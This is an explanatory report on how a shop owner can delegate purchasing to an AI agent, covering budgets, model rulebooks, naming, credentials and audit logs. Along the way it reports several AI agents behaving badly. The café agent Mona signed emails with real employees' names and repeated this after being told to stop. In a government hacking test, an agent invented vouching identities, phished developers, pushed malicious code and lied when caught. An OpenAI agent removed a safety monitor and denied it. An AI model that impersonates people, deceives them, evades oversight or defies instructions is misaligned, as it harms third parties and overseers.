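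The quality of an agent's requests for human help matters as much as their number. In Andon Labs' December trial, GPT-6.2 Astra requested help 21 times. Answering those requests would take about an hour at three minutes each. A person can answer a request in three minutes if it states the supplier, the total commitment, its length and the exit terms, but a request that says only "Accept terms?" encourages them to approve without thinking.

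### The Agent Contracts framework

Fixed rules need software that enforces them whatever the model does. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives a formal design for such software. It opens with the example of a research system in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification, undetected, for eleven days. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition, and the bill came to $47,000.

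An Agent Contract is an agreement about how an agent does a task, not a deal with a supplier. Ye and Tan write it as a list of seven elements, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

| Element | Meaning | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives, and in what form | Last year's bills |
| O, output | What it must deliver, and the minimum quality | A list of savings with evidence for each |
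| S, skills | The tools and abilities it may use | Search and email, but no loan applications |
| R, resources | A separate budget for each resource it uses up | 100,000 tokens, 50 web searches, $10,000 |
| T, time | When it starts and how long it may run | 30 days |
| Φ (phi), success | Conditions for success, each with a weight | Costs fall by 5 percent |
| Ψ (psi), termination | Events that end the work regardless of success | Budget used up, or the owner cancels |

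Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. After each step, the software counts what the agent has used, and it stops the agent as soon as any budget in R runs out. Every contract ends in one of four recorded states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated.

Unlike the other limits, the success conditions are weighted. The software adds up the weights of the conditions the agent has met, and the agent succeeds if the sum reaches a threshold. If "costs fall" has a weight of 0.8, "the owner approved every new supplier" has 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8, the agent can succeed by lowering costs even if it uses suppliers the owner hasn't approved. Anything the owner considers essential therefore belongs among the skills, resources or termination conditions.

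Under Ye and Tan's conservation rule, an agent that gives work to sub-agents can't allot them more of any resource in total than its own budget contains. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent as a reserve. With a $10,000 budget and a 10 percent reserve, three sub-agents could have $3,000 each. If one finishes after spending $1,200, the remaining $1,800 returns to the pool for the others. Sub-agents can divide their shares further under the same rule, so adding agents to the chain doesn't increase the total budget.

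Ye and Tan tested the framework in four experiments, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. They ran each problem once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the tighter limits, average use fell 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems (52.9 percent) instead of 42 (60 percent), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

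The average run without limits used fewer than 50,000 tokens, so a few very long runs must account for much of the saving. That is encouraging for anyone worried about a $47,000 bill, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary runs. The experiment also changed the token limit, the number of rounds and the agents' prompts together, so we can't tell which of them mattered most.

In the second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule, but they checked only the budgets handed out, and a program can easily be written not to hand out more than it has. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens actually used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software gets the token count for a call to the model only when the call ends, so a single large call can exceed the budget.

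The other two experiments concerned quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70 percent in an "urgent" mode with no extended reasoning and 86 percent in a "balanced" mode with more time and tokens. In 24 crisis-communication exercises, limits cut token use by 23 percent with no significant loss of quality. One agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted an answer.

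None of these experiments involved a deal with an outsider. An agent can accept a 36-month contract in a few hundred tokens, well within any limit on computing. The time limit T doesn't help either, because it applies to how long the agent runs, not how long its deals last. R can include a budget in dollars, but the packaging contract uses only $900 of it in the first month.

The framework could treat commitments as another resource, so that signing the contract would count as $32,400 against a $10,000 allowance. This limit might even be easier to enforce than one on tokens, because a contract usually states its price before anyone accepts it. But budgets would still not catch a false statement, a dishonest supplier or a promise made in an email. Ye and Tan leave for future work the question of when an agent should need human approval.

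### Developers' rules for their own models

Anything the software doesn't control depends on how the model behaves, and some developers publish rules for that behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own fixed rules at the top, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Text that the agent finds on a website has no authority by default, so an instruction on a supplier's page to choose the three-year plan doesn't count as permission from the shop owner.

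OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model should grasp what people want rather than follow instructions word for word. An agent that did this well would realise that an owner with a $10,000 budget doesn't want a $32,400 contract, even if the payment limit allows it.

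But an agent that acts on what it infers people want can also go too far, as Posta's may have done. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the revised Spec, the model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, and that a request made in one situation shouldn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, if the owner once accepts a two-year phone contract, the agent shouldn't conclude that she likes two-year contracts.

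Cornelißen also describes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. His objection seems to apply here, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. A cheap contract that runs too long would have been a better test.

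OpenAI may have weakened this protection by moving its principle on controlling side effects, the unintended results of an agent's actions, from the top level to one that users can explicitly override. Under this principle, OpenAI explained in March, a model should prefer reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises, while also weighing how quickly it can finish the task. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. A careless instruction from the shop owner, such as "don't worry about side effects", could now remove a safeguard she needs.

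Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page code is meant to keep humans in control and will guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Qwen, by contrast, turned to invoices when it reached its email limit. Microsoft's rule is clearer in that situation than a general duty to follow the user's intent, because a user who asks for as much money as possible might well want the workaround.

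Published rules are aims, however, and Microsoft's are still a draft. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A week before the revision, as Constantin notes, the company disclosed that one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so. A principal should therefore keep the most important limits where the agent can't change them, such as in the bank's settings. OpenAI doesn't rely only on the model's training for Dots either. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts.

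## Choosing the name the agent acts under

The shop owner's mandate limits what her agent may buy, spend and promise, but it doesn't specify whose name goes on the messages. In the packaging example, the agent signed with her name. A principal should choose the name before the agent sends anything, because it affects what a supplier knows when it agrees to a deal and what anyone can find out afterwards.

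### Four possible names

| Name the agent uses | What the third party learns | What someone can trace later | Cost in refused service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal's own name and accounts | Who will pay, but not that software is writing | The principal, though her acts and the agent's look alike | Low, until a site detects automation and suspends her account |
| A company's name | Which business is dealing, but not who or what is writing | The company, and the agent only if the company keeps records | Low, though some services want a named human |
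| The agent's own label, with the principal disclosed | That it is dealing with software, and for whom | Both the agent and the principal | Highest, because some sites and people turn agents away |
| An invented person | Something false | Perhaps only a payment or account record | Low until discovery, then possibly the whole relationship |

The owner's name is the easiest choice, and it gives the supplier someone to bill. But if she and the agent write from the same email address, she may be unable to show later which of them agreed to a 36-month term. A company's name has the same weakness, although suppliers are used to dealing with a firm without knowing which employee is writing to them.

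A label might read "AI purchasing agent for Ana Ruiz, Hill Street Gifts", followed by her phone number. The number matters as much as the label because it lets a supplier with doubts about a three-year order ring her.

People invented fake staff before AI agents could do it for them. Dupré (2026) reports in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* that Movchan Agency pitched stories to journalists through fake representatives, some with AI-generated faces. Dupré still identified the firm, but a journalist who wanted to question one of those publicists about a claim would have been looking for someone who didn't exist.

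A label can also wrongly present a person as an AI agent. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that Meta tested having people in a call centre make phone calls for its Muse agent. A user who gave Muse a medical detail to pass on, believing only software would handle it, might be giving it to a stranger.

### The café in Stockholm

The fullest record of an agent choosing among these names comes from Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. The company signed a lease and handed it, with some starting capital, to an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the team told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, asking for new tools if it needed them. The reported instructions set no rule about names.

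Mona read the lease and drew up a prioritized list of tasks, including registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting a deadline for a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It arranged internet access, signed a three-year electricity contract, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating. The electricity contract could outlast the experiment, and one that long would have broken the 12-month limit in the shop owner's mandate.

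Mona disclosed in the first line of its job advertisement, posted on LinkedIn and Indeed, that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). About 30 people applied, some with PhDs. One applicant, Kajetan Grzelczak, first thought the advertisement was a joke because it had appeared on 1 April, as Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports. He got the job after a 30-minute interview in which he could only hear Mona's voice. Mona had also invited candidates to in-person interviews, which it couldn't attend, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*.

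Mona was less open with the city. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After being told to stop, it wrote again under a different colleague's name, PYMNTS reports.

The repeat has at least two plausible explanations. Mona may have forgotten the instruction. When it lost track of past orders, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and Mona could have lost the reprimand in the same way. Or Mona may have understood that it should stop using one employee's name and concluded that it could still use another's. A principal can guard against both by having the email software, rather than the model, add the same signature to every message. The agent could still claim to be somebody else in the message, but the recipient would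 see that the signature contradicted it.

The two employees had more at stake than the officials did. An official who rang one of them about the application would have reached someone who hadn't written it. Whether a deal made under a borrowed name binds anyone is a separate legal question, but the person whose name was used at least bears the embarrassment. Grzelczak, a member of Mona's staff, told the news agency AFP that Mona also regularly asked him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket.

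Customers could more easily find out whom they were dealing with. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) quotes Petersson as acknowledging that visitors "don't see it's AI" because baristas serve them. But a screen on the wall describes the experiment, and a telephone lets customers talk to Mona. The café's website names the operating company, Vectorview AB, and gives an email address for Mona, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. A supplier with an unpaid bill would therefore know which company to pursue.

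Being known as an AI may have helped sales at first. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or more than $4,000, in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. In the spring, 50 to 80 curious customers came each day.

Mona also made expensive mistakes. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, and it placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. It booked an event for 150 people and did not tell the staff.

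By June, when Mona was running on GPT 5.5, the screen showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting 300,000. Much of the money spent had gone on setting up, so the 94 percent fall overstates how badly the café was trading. But the novelty had apparently worn off by November, when most days brought fewer than ten purchases and, on many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

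### What BankID stopped

Swedes prove who they are online with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to people with a national identity number. To log in or sign a document, the holder approves the request on their phone or computer with a code, fingerprint or face scan. An AI agent can't obtain a BankID, so where a service requires one, a human has to take part.

The police service for outdoor seating permits didn't require it. Mona applied there directly and included a sketch it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison quotes. The emails about alcohol didn't go through an identity check either, since a person or a program can sign an email with any name.

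Whether Mona was stopped therefore depended mostly on the channel an office happened to use, and little on how serious the act was. Anyone designing such a check should ask what a false name could achieve at that point. A false name on a sketch of some tables does little harm, but it could affect the outcome of a licence application, which depends partly on who is applying.

BankID shows that a specific person approved a login or a signature, but it doesn't show who prepared the document or whether that person read it. If a barista had signed everything Mona put in front of him, the authorities would have had a real person's identity on each form, but no more human judgement would have gone into the forms.

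### Why a goal favours a human name

Mona's reasoning was dishonest but probably sound. People tend to reply to other people, so an agent with a goal and no rule about names has a reason to use a name that gets replies.

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects sales is from phone calls. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to calls from human workers or from a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose what it was, it sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, and cut the conversation short.

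That is a very large penalty, but the experiment is old, and people are now far more used to talking to AI. It also tested a machine trying to sell to consumers. A packaging supplier contacted by a customer's agent could gain an order, so it has more reason to keep talking. About 30 people answered Mona's advertisement even though its first line disclosed the AI, which suggests the penalty can be small when the other side wants what the agent is offering.

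Later work complicates the case for hiding the use of AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than those who kept quiet, but those exposed by somebody else were trusted least. These experiments studied humans using AI as a tool, and people may react more or less strongly to an agent that negotiates by itself.

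If the same pattern holds for agents, whether a shop benefits from hiding that its agent is an AI depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose the agent writes to 100 suppliers. If it discloses that it is an AI, ten don't reply. If it poses as a person and is found out, 40 stop dealing with the shop. Hiding then loses fewer suppliers on average as long as the chance of being found out is below 25 percent.

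The agent and the owner would also count those losses over different periods. An agent with 72 hours to make money will probably have finished before anybody discovers the false name, while the owner will still need suppliers next year. She therefore has a selfish reason to forbid false names, besides the obvious one that they are lies.

It would help if agents at least admitted to being AI when asked. Many don't, particularly if their instructions give them a human role. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, Diep (2025) gave professional roles to 16 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and asked about their expertise in 19,200 trials. At the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI in 30.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for those playing a neurosurgeon. Disclosure rose sharply when the instructions explicitly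 permitted it.

Those figures don't cover the closed models behind most commercial agents, and an interview about a neurosurgeon's training is unlike a purchase. But the figures suggest that an owner who calls her agent "Anna from purchasing" may unintentionally be telling it to conceal that it is an AI. She can easily add an explicit line to the mandate, such as "always say that you are an AI if anyone asks".

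### Fake people who vouched for each other

Mona used the names of real people, but in July 2026 an agent invented people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well AI models can hack. The institute found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). An Anthropic agent took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI agent took the other two (Carrier Management, 2026).

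In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a real open-source software project to accept malicious code. Strangers can propose changes to such projects, and volunteers called maintainers decide which to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, created fake online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve the code, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A second fake identity publicly vouched for the first, DHInsights reports. The agent also sent real developers phishing emails, which are meant to trick recipients into giving something away, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

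When a human reviewer publicly called the code malware, the agent claimed it had made an innocent mistake. It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, kept pushing for approval, and considered returning under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The claim of "no harm" leaves out the time that developers who had not agreed to take part spent reading the code and arguing with a deceptive account. Maintainers who have been through this may also be more suspicious of newcomers, which hurts honest beginners.

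The second identity is the most worrying detail for anyone who deals with strangers online. A single false name hides information from the third party, and a second false person who agrees with the first also adds evidence that looks independent. A supplier who asks a new customer for a trade reference relies on such evidence, and an agent could write the reference as easily as the order. The maintainer was safe because a human had judged the code on its merits, regardless of who recommended it. Similarly, a supplier could protect itself against false references by asking for payment in advance.

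The test conditions limit what this incident shows about ordinary use. The institute had turned off the models' safety filters, as Willison notes, and it asked readers to interpret the results "with caution and nuance" because the testers' own decisions had made the actions possible, according to Cyber Daily. Anthropic and OpenAI said the conditions did not represent normal use, according to UC Today's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI Agents Used Fake Identities in UK Cyber Tests*. These objections are fair, and a hacking test can't show how often shopping agents invent people. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute said it had never before seen deception this severe aimed at a real person, according to Pinsent Masons. Mona also used false names while running a café under normal working conditions.

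GitHub, where the agent was active, confirmed that this broke its terms of service. The company can close accounts for such a breach, but it couldn't have warned the maintainer beforehand.

### What disclosure laws require

The broadest disclosure duty is in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, a duty that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet.

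Mona emailed the licensing department some months before the rule applied. Today the rule would probably cover those emails, since an official who reads and answers an agent's email is arguably interacting with the agent directly.

The duty has three relevant gaps. First, it falls on the provider who designs the system, so a shop owner who tells a properly designed agent to sign as "Anna" may not be breaking it herself. Second, it protects people, so it doesn't apply when an agent fills in a form that only another program reads. Third, it requires disclosing that an AI is involved but not whose AI it is, so a supplier could receive a lawful message from an agent and still not know whom to bill.

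American states have passed narrower laws. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. But the law defines "online" as on a public-facing website or application, which seems to leave out private email. It also requires intent, so an owner who didn't know that her agent was posing as a human could say that she hadn't intended to mislead anyone.

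In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose that use if the consumer clearly asks. A 2025 Maine law forbids businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they disclose that it isn't.

Legislators wrote these rules with a company's chatbot and a member of the public in mind. In the packaging deal, the software works for the buyer, and the party that doesn't know about it is a business. Neither Utah's rule nor Maine's protects the supplier, and California's probably doesn't if the parties deal by email. General fraud law still applies to lies that cause a loss, but a false first name on an otherwise honest order may cause none. For now, a supplier that wants to know whether it is dealing with software would do better to ask, and to make a truthful answer a term of the contract.

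### Using the principal's login

An agent that shops through its owner's account can be mistaken for the owner without entering a false name. The account shows the owner's name, card and order history, so the seller assumes that the owner is placing the order.

Many sites' terms forbid agents to use their owners' accounts, either by banning automated access or by prohibiting users from sharing their passwords. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has explicitly barred "buy-for-me agents" and other systems that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. A site that catches such an agent can close the account, and the owner may then lose her purchase history and seller ratings.

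In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself. It alleged that Comet disguised its automated visits as ordinary ones from Google's Chrome browser, and that Perplexity got round a technical block within a day. Perplexity answered that an assistant acting on a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user, and that Amazon wanted to keep shoppers looking at its advertisements.

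Both sides had a commercial motive, and Perplexity's concern about labels was reasonable, since a site that can recognise an agent can also refuse it. But an agent that hides to preserve its user's choice prevents the site from deciding whether to accept it.

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. She found that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The federal appeals court paused the order later that month, so Comet could continue for the time being.

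Her reasoning fits an older decision from the same appeals court. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent, and the court held that this consent wasn't enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. Jamie Dimon's objection to outside agents in JPMorgan's customer accounts rests on much the same idea, that both the customer and the business have to agree.

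The shop owner's agent may therefore lack permission to use a site even if she has given it a password. If a supplier allows several users on one business account, she can add the agent as a separate user with its own login, label and spending limit. If a site bans agents, her agent can prepare the order and she can place it herself, which takes a few minutes and gives her a chance to read the terms.

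## Proving the agent's authority and keeping a record

A fraudster can type a label such as "AI purchasing agent for Ana Ruiz, Hill Street Gifts" as easily as Ruiz's agent can. A packaging supplier could ring the shop to check, which makes sense for a three-year order but not for a $40 one. Engineers have designed several kinds of proof that a supplier's software can check almost instantly, and nearly all of them rely on digital signatures. These proofs are good at showing that somebody gave an agent permission, but much worse at showing what that person wanted.

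### How a digital signature works

A person who signs digitally has two linked keys, which are very long numbers. She keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a message, her software computes a short code from the text, called a hash, and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Changing even one character of the text produces a completely different hash. Anyone who has the message, the signature and her public key can check that they match. If somebody changes a $10,000 limit in the message to $100,000, the check fails, and making a new valid signature without the private key would take impractically long.

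A match shows only that someone with the private key signed that exact text. A party the supplier trusts, such as a bank or a login provider, still has to confirm that the key belongs to the shop owner. If that party identified the wrong person, every later check will pass even though the key belongs to someone else.

### Checking an agent before a deal

A credential is a digitally signed statement that others can check. The shop owner's agent could use one as follows:

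1. The owner proves her identity to her bank or login provider, which confirms her public key.
2. The software that runs her agent creates a separate pair of keys for it. She signs a credential containing the agent's public key, her limits, an expiry date and a web address that shows whether she has cancelled the credential.
3. The agent agrees terms with a supplier, signs its offer with its own private key and sends the credential along with it.
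4. The supplier's software checks both signatures, compares the offer with the limits, reads the expiry date and looks up whether the credential is still valid.
5. If every check passes, the supplier accepts and both sides keep signed copies. Otherwise it refuses or contacts the owner.

The agent signs each offer with its private key, so a thief who copies the credential file but not the key can't sign offers. Each signed offer should also include a date, a unique number and the supplier's name, so that nobody can submit it twice or send it to another seller.

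Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires, perhaps because the owner has found a mistake in the limits. It takes effect with each supplier only when that supplier next checks for cancellations, so one that updates its list of cancelled credentials once a day may accept an offer up to 24 hours after the owner cancels. Revocation, like expiry, leaves existing deals in place.

Suppose the owner had signed the limits from her fuller mandate, and her agent presented the packaging contract on day 12.

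| Check | Packaging contract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's signature | Genuine | Pass |
| Agent's signature | Matches the key in the credential | Pass |
| Expiry | Day 12 of 30 | Pass |
| Revocation | Owner has not cancelled | Pass |
| Single payment | $900 against a limit of $1,000 | Pass |
| Total commitment | $32,400 against a limit of $10,000 | Refuse |
| Contract length | 36 months against a limit of 12 | Refuse |

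This contract passes the cryptographic checks. The supplier's software rejects it after a multiplication and two comparisons, which it can make only if the credential contains the right limits. If the owner had signed her original limits, a $10,000 budget and a $1,000 payment cap, the software might have counted only the $900 due that month against the budget and accepted the contract.

A supplier that has received a signed $10,000 limit will find it hard to claim later that it thought the agent could agree to a $32,400 order. This gives the supplier a reason to refuse the order, even though it would lose a large sale. The owner's software should also compare the order with the limit before the agent signs anything, so that the supplier's check is a backup.

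### Building on existing logins

Much of the technology for proving an agent's authority already exists. When someone lets a calendar app read their flight bookings, the airline asks them to log in and approve, then gives the app an access token, a string of characters that lets it read the bookings without the user's password. This system is called OAuth 2.0. An extension, OpenID Connect, lets a login provider such as Google issue a signed token identifying the user.

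*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding two more tokens to that identity token. An agent-ID token describes the agent, with a unique identifier and perhaps its abilities and known weaknesses. A delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for her. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. It should also include an expiry date or a way to check whether it has been revoked, and it can carry a summary of the goal and an address for logs.

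South and colleagues don't trust plain language to set an agent's limits, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places. They suggest having a language model turn the user's sentence into a structured rule, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. For example, "nothing long-term" might become "maximum 12 months". They admit that users may miss errors in the translation, especially when the rules are long.

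Their preferred rules limit which files, accounts and services an agent can reach, since software can list these much more easily than it can list acceptable tasks. This would work well for an agent that tidies folders but would protect the shop owner less, because an agent with permission to use a supplier's order page can choose either a one-month or a 36-month contract there.

The login standards are used across the web, but the delegation token is still a proposal. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes another extension with similar aims.

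### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed credentials for purchases, which it calls mandates. The term is narrower here than when it means the owner's full instructions to her agent. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of buying. In the one where the user is present, the merchant signs the final basket and price, and the agent passes them to a screen that no language model controls, where the user approves the purchase. Both of the resulting mandates include a hash of the signed basket, so nobody can use the approval to pay for a different basket.

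A user who will be away approves "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits and the agent's public key. An open mandate might allow the agent to spend up to $500 on boxes from three named suppliers before Friday. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check these against the open mandates and return signed receipts. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, because the agent is filling in the details without knowing the user's intentions.

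AP2 also divides the owner's limits between the parties, so it could fail to block the packaging contract. The payment companies would see a $900 charge, while the supplier would see a 36-month term but perhaps not her spending limits. Her limit on total commitment would therefore have to be in the Checkout Mandate, where the supplier could compare it with the contract. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2 by defining the data and how to check it, but the limit would help her only with suppliers whose software supports it.

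Version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment whose security they could test, so they built their own. AP2 has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, according to technical notes for FARIGATE, a program that checks AP2 mandates.

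### Signed web requests and card networks

Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* points out that AP2 shows that a user's signature covers a purchase but doesn't establish which agent is making it. Signed web requests address that problem. The company operating an agent publishes a public key at a known web address, and its software signs each request it sends. The website fetches the key and checks the signature before deciding how to respond.

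Ordinary browsers and bots identify themselves with a line of text that any program can copy. That is why Amazon could accuse Perplexity of passing off Comet's visits as Chrome's. A signature is much harder to fake, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. But the signature usually identifies the operator, not the customer. A supplier could be sure that ChatGPT sent an order without knowing whether Ana Ruiz had asked for it.

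Card networks deal with both the customer's bank and the merchant, so they can connect the two. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signature to an agent's web requests to identify the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number, which the bank can cancel without replacing the customer's card. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live purchases by agents in July 2026. It also reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse, with purchases averaging more than $200. Merchants are therefore receiving agents' orders whether or not they can check a credential.

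These systems don't yet form one standard. EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is working on a way to show everyone involved in a card payment what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Meta and the software company Sierra are developing another standard with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. A small packaging supplier can hardly maintain software for every standard, so it will most likely accept whatever its payment company supports.

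### Where US standards stand

The United States has no finished standard for agent identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with a concept paper on 5 February 2026, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists even the draft project description as a future step.

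The proposed project would start with agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources. That is reasonable, since a company can control its own agents, but a supplier receiving an order from a stranger's agent needs help more urgently. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, acknowledges that consumers' agents are the harder case, because a business has little control over their identity and may not be able to tell them from people. It describes FIDO's work on linking agents to their users as being at an early stage.

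Other work is further along. NIST (2026) finalised guidance in September on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. It would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and direct NIST to find or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority.

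### Passing authority to another agent

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants that passes authority from a human through one or more agents to the one that acts. Authority should shrink or stay the same at each step, since an agent can't grant authority it doesn't have.

Suppose the owner's agent hires a sub-agent to buy boxes.

| Limit | Owner to agent | Agent to sub-agent | What the sub-agent may do |
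|---|---|---|---|
| Total commitment | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Kinds of deal | Packaging, cleaning, phone, software | Packaging | Packaging |
| Contract length | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Time left | 18 days | 7 days | 7 days |

For each numerical limit, the lowest value in the chain of credentials applies. The agent granted 24-month contracts either by mistake or in an attempt to exceed its authority, and a strict supplier would reject the sub-agent's whole credential. The supplier needs both credentials to check that the owner signed the agent's key, that the agent signed the sub-agent's key, and that the agent raised no limit. If the owner revokes the agent's credential, the sub-agent's must become invalid too.

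Comparing limits does not prevent overspending when several deals draw on the same budget. The agent may have already committed $8,500 of its $10,000 budget elsewhere, while the sub-agent's credential still allows it to spend $2,000. A supplier could then accept a $1,900 order that passes every check on the credential but brings the total to $10,400. The agent's software should set aside $2,000 when it hires the sub-agent, as Ye and Tan's conservation rule requires, or a bank should keep a running total that every supplier checks before accepting an order.

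In practice, a supplier can rarely check such a chain. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace authority back to the original human. AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between agents. For now, the owner would do better to forbid sub-agents from signing contracts. They can still compare prices and report back, and her main agent can present its own credential.

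### What belongs in the log

Credentials show what an agent was permitted to do, but a dispute usually also depends on what it did. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that shares an existing company account with broad permissions. The agent places orders outside company policy and changes suppliers' bank details. Investigators then have to piece together what happened from chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which gives a clear picture on its own.

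If the agent uses the owner's login, nobody can tell the two apart in any audit log, as the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST.

A useful log for the shop would contain the following.

| Entry | What to save |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner's exact words, the limits and any later changes |
| Model version | The model, its standing instructions and the tools available |
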